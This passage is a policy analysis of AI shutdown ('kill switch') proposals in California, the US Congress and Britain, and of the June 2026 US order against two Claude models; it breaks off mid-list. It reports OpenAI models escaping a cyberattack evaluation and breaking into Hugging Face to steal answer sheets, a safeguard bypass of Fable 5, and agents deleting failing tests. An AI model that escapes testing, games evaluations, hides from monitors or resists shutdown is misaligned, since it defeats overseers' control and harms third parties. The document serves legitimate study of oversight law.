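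Verifiers would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would receive their findings unredacted. Under SB 1047, developers could have redacted auditors' reports before publishing them, and the Attorney General would have received the full version only on request. The state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

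It is hard for a verifier to stay independent when the developer it checks is also its customer. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI observes in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifier. This decision is especially important for a kill switch because a failed drill could delay a product launch, and the developer would know which verifier had failed it.

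There are also not yet enough independent evaluators to audit every large developer in depth, according to Wiblin. A shutdown test needs staff who understand a company's servers, accounts and agents well enough to notice any the company has left out.

### When the state could order a shutdown

Developers would normally stop their own models. The state's power is for a developer that is not already acting against an imminent danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, drawing on the Turkish news agency Anadolu, sets out the conditions:

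- Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
- They must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- The order takes effect immediately, before any court has reviewed it. The developer can challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction.
- Officials must lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
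- The Office of Emergency Services investigates afterwards and updates the state's safety guidance.

The order must take effect immediately because a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage during a week of hearings. But a company may then lose most of its income before a judge has heard its side. The requirement for compelling evidence, the chance of an injunction and the duty to lift the order all limit the damage from a mistaken decision.

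The evidence requirement makes the state a late backstop. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, doubt is enough for a pause, while state officials would need compelling evidence, often from the developer or its verifier. The recommendations would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to two, but an agent can do harm within two days. A verifier working inside the company might report the problem sooner.

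The least restrictive measure available depends on which controls the developer has built. If officials want to disable only a model's ability to run code, the developer must be able to switch off that feature separately. California's standards would have to require partial controls as well as a full stop. Otherwise, an order meant to be narrow could cut off everyone, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did.

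The recommendations would avoid the gap in EU law on general-purpose models by creating the power to order a shutdown and requiring a tested ability to carry it out.

### The bill and the recommendations compared

| Question | SB 1047 (2024) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Training, covered models and their derivatives | The dangerous model, or as much of its activity as removes the threat |
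| Which copies count | Those the developer controls, plus resources of large cluster customers | The developer's models; tests consider weights copied elsewhere |
| What triggers the stop | Conditions in the developer's protocol | The developer's plan; for a state order, compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer, or the state if the developer is not acting |
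| How fast | "Promptly" | State orders take effect immediately |
| State after the stop | Developer considers disruption to critical infrastructure | State uses the least restrictive measure |
| Proof that it works | Yearly audit of compliance | A tested plan, attacks on it and a verifier's checks |
| Who may restart | No rule | State lifts its order when the imminent danger has passed |

The 2026 plan improves on SB 1047 most in how it handles proof and who decides. It also begins to address restarting a model, which SB 1047 ignored. But lifting a shutdown order only removes a legal barrier to restarting. Suppose a model has escaped its test environment, and the developer has stopped it and closed the route it used. The imminent danger has passed, but the model may try another route if it is restarted. A standard should specify what evidence the developer needs before restarting the model,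 whether the state or the developer ordered the stop.

The future standards also need to set a deadline for completing a shutdown. "Immediately" specifies when a developer must begin to obey, but a developer whose model runs on three cloud platforms also has to know whether it has ten minutes or a day to finish. The standards must also specify how verifiers treat copies on other companies' servers, and what a hospital or power company that depends on the model should receive in place of its output. No standard can guarantee the shutdown of weights that a model has already copied to an unknown machine, though tests can measure how well the developer prevents and detects the copying.

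The clearest step backwards concerns cloud companies. SB 1047 gave cluster operators their own shutdown duty, but the duties in the governor's summary fall on AI companies. If a developer's controls fail, the data centre operator may be the only one left who can stop the model. Lawmakers could restore the 2024 clause with a threshold that also covers large-scale inference.

### Where the proposals stand

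None of this was law in early December 2026. The recommendations still lacked statutory wording because legislators could introduce new bills only once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", along with standards, independent verification and fuller incident reporting.

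When the shutdown duty would take effect depends on how the legislature passes it. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when signed but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but they could lose few of their own votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If a session ended in February 2027, the shutdown duty could begin in May, when the state is due to publish its criteria for verifiers. Developers would then need a verified shutdown plan before anyone was licensed to verify it, unless the law phased in the verification requirement.

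Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar had co-led the expert group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto. According to Wiblin, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Supporting evaluators does not commit either company to accepting state shutdown orders. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit that California's Attorney General brought in November over its safeguards and monitoring.

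Bullock had expected the kill-switch section to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised by its treatment of emergency powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, praised the combination of state standards and independent verification and asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. The governor's office selected these comments for a page of endorsements, so they provide little evidence of how widely experts agree.

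Opponents would probably challenge the rules in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies companies due process. The argument about borders applies particularly well to a hosted model. Cutting off only Californians would leave the danger in place, but stopping the model everywhere would apply a California order to customers in Texas and Germany. Lawmakers could limit that problem by aiming the order at the developer's own conduct in California, but many of the servers may be in other states.

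The report deals only with catastrophic risk, and CalMatters notes that it does not cover automated discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. A faulty credit-scoring system would therefore not justify an emergency order under the plan, although the EU requires credit-scoring systems to have a stop button.

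## The kill-switch bills in the US Congress

When Newsom took California's plan to Washington in November 2026, members of Congress had already written kill-switch bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would impose a similar requirement but leave the decision to stop a model to the companies. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for organisations that use AI agents. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026.

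### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Unlike SB 1047, the federal bill uses cost alone, and the cost of the same amount of computing falls as chips improve. If prices halved, computing that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the bill does not specify whether the Secretary should apply the old price or the new one.

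The bill imposes duties on a company that operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It covers only companies that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

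Because the revenue condition applies to the previous year, a start-up that released its first large model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would have no duties until January 2028. A laboratory that built a very capable model but sold nothing would have none.

The first condition could cover companies that did not develop the model. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model operates a system that incorporates it, and might earn enough to qualify. Covering cloud companies would restore part of the second switch that SB 1047 gave to cluster operators. But the duty is to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", so a cloud company could argue that the model belongs to its developer.

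The Secretary would have to update the definitions, including their thresholds, by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, and how developers make their models' weights available.

### Four capabilities and a range of milder measures

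Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut down the technology.

A "use pattern" might be a series of requests to find the same flaw in a bank's software, sent from hundreds of accounts. Blocking the pattern could stop the attack without cutting off other customers. The risk can be far less serious than a catastrophe, such as a violation of the company's terms of service. The bill doesn't make clear whether a company must act whenever the Secretary identifies an account or must only be able to act.

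The Secretary must also consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper. Under this framework, once there was evidence of a credible risk, the company could slow inference, limit users' access, reduce the computing power available to the model or disable one of its capabilities before suspending the model or shutting it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

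Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 1047 contains anything as concrete for the people who depend on a model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes. If the developer has to stop the model, the hospital could continue with last year's version, but only if both had prepared before the emergency. The developer must have kept the old version ready to run, with enough servers for it, and checked that it does not share the fault. The hospital must have tested its own software with the older model.

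But the Secretary only has to consider these measures, along with the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. A rule that required just the four capabilities would satisfy the bill.

### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which exclude events during red-teaming or other structured testing:

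- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, so a credible risk is not enough, but three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Public descriptions of this power do not quite match these conditions. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's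 *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders for a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm.

The loss-of-control category is especially broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a model over one deleted test. But a company must report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the agency read the definition literally, it could receive a few serious reports among thousands of trivial ones.

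The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would have neither direct access to developers' servers nor a universal switch. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on each order.

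A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the department's order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. A company could therefore spend a week without its main product before learning the result. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The civil penalty is up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year (about $20 million a day) from one model could lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing, although a shutdown would also save some computing costs. The threat of a court order may therefore matter more than the fine. The bill lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue.

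### The bill against the eight questions

| Question | What the bill fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Inference, users' access, selected accounts and "such technology" | What a shutdown includes beyond stopping inference |
| Which copies count | The covered technology "of" the company | Copies on other companies' machines and published weights |
| What triggers the stop | For an order, a covered incident that has occurred | When a company must use its own control |
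| Who decides | The company, or the Secretary after an incident | Who has the authority inside the company |
| How fast | Confirmation "as soon as practicable" | Any time limit |
| State after the stop | The company keeps weights and records and notifies users | Whether dependent services get a backup |
| Proof that it works | A government review after the company confirms compliance | Any test before an order |
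| Who may restart | Nothing | Who lifts an order, and on what evidence |

The bill does not define "shut down", the capability its title refers to. Courts usually try to give each item in a legal list its own meaning, so shutting down a model should involve more than stopping inference or ending users' access. It might mean cutting power to the servers, ending further training, or stopping the programs that turn the model's output into action. It cannot mean deleting the weights, because a company under an order must preserve them.

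The last possibility would make the biggest difference. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software and hardware that operate autonomously by using AI, so "such technology" could include an agent program as well as the model behind it. Under that reading, a company would need to stop its agents' queued tasks, but another company could read the same words as requiring it only to switch off the model's servers. SB 1047 at least defined a full shutdown, and its definition covered training.

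The bill is also unclear about what a company must do with copies it can't reach. If "a covered technology of such covered entity" includes the Pentagon's copies of Claude, which Anthropic says it cannot control, the company could not comply without changing how it supplies the military. A company that sells a hosted service and also publishes the model's weights would face the same problem. The Secretary may consider the release of weights when updating the definitions, but the bill does not specify whether releasing them should lead to an exemption, a stricter duty or a ban.

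### No deadline and no drill

The bill sets no specific time limit for an emergency shutdown. The closest it comes is requiring the company to preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable." The company must stop the model before it can confirm having done so, so the phrase applies indirectly to the shutdown, but one company may consider ten minutes practicable and another two days. The Secretary could write a deadline into an order, but a company that learned of the deadline only then would have had no chance to design its controls to meet it.

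The timetable has a similar problem. The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA's standards for shutting down a model are due after 180 days, so companies could have to maintain a shutdown capability for three months before the standards are published. The standards are also voluntary and, unlike Europe's harmonised standards, would carry no presumption of compliance.

Ninety days is very little time for CISA to define the covered companies and specify four controls for systems it doesn't operate. The United States took six years after the Deepwater Horizon accident to adopt the Well Control Rule, even though its drafters could draw on decades of experience with blowout preventers. CISA would probably repeat the wording of the statute at first and improve its rule in one of the yearly updates.

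The bill requires no test of the control before an order. The Secretary could use the bill's investigation and subpoena powers to ask a company for test results, but the company is not obliged to have any. The mandatory government review comes only after the company confirms that it has carried out an order. The first full trial of the control could therefore take place during a real emergency.

Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable when a company finds a fault in a drill and repairs it within days. But the clause applies to the whole section of law, including the duties under an emergency order.

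Suppose the Secretary orders a company to stop a model, but a software fault prevents the command from reaching 60 of the company's 900 groups of servers. The model keeps running on them for 20 days while engineers repair the control. At $20 million a day, the penalty could reach $400 million, but the company could argue that it owes nothing because it corrected the defect within 30 days. Those 30 days begin only when somebody discovers the fault, so a company that never tested its control would have the same defence as one that tested it every week.

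The Secretary might reply that the defect excuses the faulty control but not the failure to obey, since engineers could have switched off the 60 groups by hand. That reading is sensible, but the clause does not make the distinction. Congress could fix the clause by excluding emergency orders from the 30-day allowance and starting the period on the date of the last scheduled test, so that a company that skipped its tests could not rely on the allowance.

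### Would the Hugging Face incident count?

The sponsors wrote in July that their bill addresses the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), OpenAI was internally testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the incident "unprecedented". Semafor reported that the models were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets.

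The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. They used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services as part of the effort to breach Hugging Face, and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

OpenAI would have a good argument that this was not a covered incident. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a planned evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. "Other structured testing" must therefore lack at least one of these features, which could be the controlled environment. On this reading, an evaluation still counts as structured testing even if the models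 escape from it.

The exclusion also has a good purpose, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. If every attempt by a model to resist shutdown in a laboratory led to a federal report, and possibly an order, companies would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests.

The government could answer that the exclusion protects only the test, not everything that follows from it. The bill covers events "outside of" structured testing, and Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's test in the ordinary sense. Nobody had designed the four days on the internet or agreed to be a target. "Other structured testing" could mean tests that use no adversarial methods, such as a standard set of programming problems. The exclusion's purpose also supports the government's reading, because a developer can study dangerous behaviour freely without being allowed to let it reach other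 people's computers.

Even then, the incident would have to fit one of the four categories. The obvious one is loss of control, for which the bill gives the example of a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI could reply that the models were pursuing the goal it intended, doing well on the evaluation, and that only their methods were wrong. The government would say that stealing the answers was itself an unintended goal. The bill doesn't distinguish goals from methods, and a model that pursues a legitimate goal by criminal means is among the cases a shutdown law most needs to cover.

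The requirement that a company offer the technology to third parties also makes it unclear whether the bill covers models in development. Suppose one of the models in such a test has not yet gone on sale. On a narrow reading, a company has duties only for "such technology" as it makes available to others, so the bill would not cover the unreleased model. On a broader reading, a company that qualifies through the products it already sells has duties for every model that meets the cost threshold. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, so the bill would cover the unreleased one too.

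The broader reading fits the text slightly better, because the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of development, not release. The sponsors' announcement supports both sides. It names the OpenAI incident as a problem the bill addresses, but also refers to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The government has the better case that the break-in would count, but the case is not strong enough for a company to know in advance that it must report.

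A clearer definition would end the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer that the tester neither controls nor has permission to test. Developers could still run any experiment inside their own sandbox, but they would have to treat an escape as an incident, whatever the test's purpose and whether or not the model was on sale.

Coverage alone would not have stopped the attack. The models were online for four days, and even if OpenAI had noticed their escape on the first day, it could have waited until the fifteenth day to report it. Hugging Face couldn't have asked OpenAI to stop the models, because it didn't know whose they were. The bill requires a company to be able to stop a system but doesn't require the company to monitor it, and it gives victims no way to request a shutdown.

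### Kennedy's bill and the Senate exchange

Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a vote but fails if a single senator objects. A News reported that Kennedy said anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. Developers, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* described mechanisms that could slow an agent as well as halt it.

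Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, warning that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay.

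Kennedy admitted that the bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. His description of a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off" is accurate, but it also shows why Paul's question was hard to answer. If a pharmacy's software uses an advanced model to check for dangerous drug combinations, the emergency shut-off could be in the pharmacy's program, at the software company or at the model's developer. Stopping the check could also be dangerous if pharmacists rely on it.

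The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act address part of Paul's objection. The Act wouldn't cover a doctor who uses a prescription tool, because the doctor doesn't earn $500 million from selling access to AI. But a large medical-software company might, and it could have duties under the Act if its product incorporates a covered model. Paul's example therefore still partly applies to the House bill, even though that bill is narrower. The best reply is the provision for moving dependent operations to a backup, but the House bill includes it only as something for CISA to consider.

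Kennedy's complaint about delay also has some support. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that Senator Chuck Schumer had met lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and that Congress had passed no safeguards on AI development since. But a committee with a short deadline and a precise task could have supplied the details that Kennedy's bill needed. Paul's proposed study was broader and would not necessarily have produced a specification.

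Leaving the switch to the companies keeps the government from ordering a shutdown for political reasons or on poor evidence. It also lets engineers act without waiting for officials. But a developer loses revenue and customers when it stops a model, and outsiders may suffer much of the harm if it keeps the model running. Kennedy's approach provides no remedy if the developer waits too long. The House bill also gives companies the first chance to act, but it lets the Secretary issue an order if they fail to.

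A broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has the opposite gap. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order developers to suspend or restrict their models but would not explicitly require developers to be technically able to do so. It also would not require the government to check that a developer had obeyed.

A month after the exchange, the legal publication Lawfare published *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, in which Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The criticism fits Kennedy's bill well on the last two points, but he answered the first by leaving the decision to the companies.

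Klaassen and Frazier's criticism applies less evenly to the House bill, which identifies the official who may issue an order and lists the incidents that justify one. Some of those incidents are too broad, but a court would have a list to interpret. They are right that the bill leaves unclear what the switch turns off, because it doesn't define "shut down". Even if the bill fully addressed their three points, it would still lack a deadline, a test and a rule for restarting.

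### Standards for the organisations that run agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns customers that deploy AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to publish standards and guidance on deploying agents securely. These would cover how organisations verify what their agents do, evaluate the agents' security and reliability, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would also call on organisations to keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents".

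An organisation needs these to use a shutdown control precisely, although they are not shutdown controls themselves. Suppose a company runs 300 agents and learns that an attacker has taken over one of its cloud accounts. An up-to-date inventory might show that 12 agents hold the password to that account. Staff could stop those 12 and revoke the password, then use the logs to find the payments and messages that need correcting. Without the inventory, they would have to stop all 300 or search for the right ones while the attack continued.

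An inventory lists only the agents an organisation knows about, so it would miss one that an employee had set up privately or that another agent had started. The word "continuous" suggests that the organisation should keep searching for new agents, not just fill in a form once a year. NIST would have to decide how often organisations should search and how to test whether the search works, for example by planting an unregistered agent and timing how long staff take to find it.

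NIST would work with CISA to make sure federal civilian agencies apply the standards. The bill provides only guidance for private companies, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty comparable to those in the House bill. The two bills could complement each other, because the House bill would let a developer stop its model and NIST's standards would help customers find and stop the programs that use it. Neither bill would require the developer and the customer to rehearse a shutdown together, although a fault could easily remain hidden in the connection between their systems.

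### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act has support in both parties and from several AI safety groups. Its sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. The poll shows that people like the idea, but not which of the many possible versions they would accept. In an August interview, Rep. Ted Lieu called for the bill to pass before the end of 2026 (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

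Others were less hopeful. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggested that the chance of passing any AI safety legislation before the November elections might be remote. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no progress. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Bhargava hesitated to predict significant opposition to the House bill because of the bipartisan interest. There may be little opposition to the principle, but Kennedy's bill failed to advance after an objection from his own party.

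Paul's objection blocked only the fast route for the Emergency Button Act, and Kennedy could still seek a committee hearing or a floor vote. However, he told Fox News that there was "no appetite" for AI regulation among his Republican colleagues. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios reported on 3 September, also remains a proposal. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, and could revise them to define a shutdown, set a deadline and require a test.

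## The June 2026 order against two Claude models and the British data-centre proposal

The House bill and the California plan would let the government order shutdowns and require companies to be able to carry them out. In June 2026, when no such requirement existed, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In Britain, a group of MPs proposed letting a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Later regulations would specify how.

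### What the Commerce Department ordered

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a limited group.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90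 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the administration had still not commented on its reasons several days later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

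### An export law used as a stop

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second ground odd, because the order covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled.

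It is also unclear whether a company exports a model by letting someone use it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a French engineer in Boston a copy of Anthropic's weights would probably count as an export to France. But an engineer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

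The government could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that the regulations do not treat sharing ordinary finished software with a foreigner as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

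The use of export-control law also limited what the order could achieve, because export controls restrict who may receive a technology but do not forbid a company from running it at home. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could have complied fully while keeping both models running for them. An American criminal could then have continued using the bypass.

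### Why everyone lost access

To apply the order only to foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States. Checking passports might have worked for individual subscribers, given enough time, but many requests come from other companies' software.

Suppose a software company in Ohio has 300 employees, 20 of them on work visas. All 300 use a coding tool that reaches Fable 5 through a single company key. The company's public chatbot uses the same key, so Anthropic sees one American customer. The company could identify the 20 employees from its personnel files, but it doesn't know the nationalities of the chatbot's visitors. National Law Review warns that companies may have to control not just direct logins but also access through internal tools and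 autonomous agents.

In an emergency, an operator can stop some uses of a system and leave others running only if it has already recorded the information that distinguishes them. European trading firms can cancel one algorithm's orders because each order carries a label identifying the algorithm. Requests to Claude identified the user's account but not the user's citizenship.

On 26 June, as a first step in restoring access, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter giving permission. Anthropic could restore access selectively because it knows which organisation holds each account. If officials had asked on 12 June which controls the company had, they could have ordered a stop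 for selected customers only from the start. They would also have had a reason to exempt Anthropic's staff, since any foreign engineer who worked on the safeguards lost access to the models that needed repair.

### Services that relied on the models

Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice, but its customers got no warning. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, but customers could use them as a fallback only if their software was ready for the change. A program that requests Fable 5 by name fails until someone edits the name or the program switches to another model automatically. Other programs request the newest model or use routing software to choose one. National Law Review advised companies to check all these types of programs, because a forgotten system might still point to a withdrawn model.

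Mondaq's article gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent registers new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. The contract would give the practice little protection, because Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the model in Britain would not help either, because the developer could still shut the service down remotely. The article recommends using older models where they are good enough, arranging a second supplier or a manual procedure, and testing the plan.

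This advice is sensible, but it leaves the whole burden with the customer. A small accountancy practice can keep a paper form ready, but it cannot make a developer keep an older model running. In June the older models were available because Anthropic was already selling them, and no rule required it to keep them as a reserve.

The timing probably helped as well. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been public for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt important processes around it. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would disrupt customers much more, especially if the order also covered its predecessor.

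### The terms of the return

Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, but nobody had specified the conditions for restoring access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides negotiated the conditions instead. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that, in the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more widely with the government. An outsider could test the filter that Anthropic trained to block the demonstrated bypass,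 but a promise of cooperation is much harder to test. A company that had to satisfy such a promise before restarting would not know when it had done enough.

After its return, Fable 5 also began falling back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). A customer that had tested its software with Fable 5 in early June would have had to retest it.

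In its statement, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but argued that this order met none of those standards. The company also warned that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a short pause while officials examine a new bypass, provided the order sets a review date.

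The June 2026 order was an easy test of a shutdown control. Anthropic controlled access to both models and obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. Neither model resisted, and nobody needed to find a stolen copy. Anthropic cut off customers' access, which does not show whether it could have stopped all internal use, ended a training run or halted agents partway through their tasks. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic disabled the models late on 12 June, which suggests that the shutdown took a few hours at most, though this is only a rough estimate.

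### New Clause 12

The British proposal, which would apply to data centres, is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill updates the UK's cybersecurity rules and extends them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, tabled the amendment before the American order, and eleven other MPs signed it, among them Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

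UK Parliament's *Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the text of New Clause 12. Regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something has compromised a relevant network or information system.
- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
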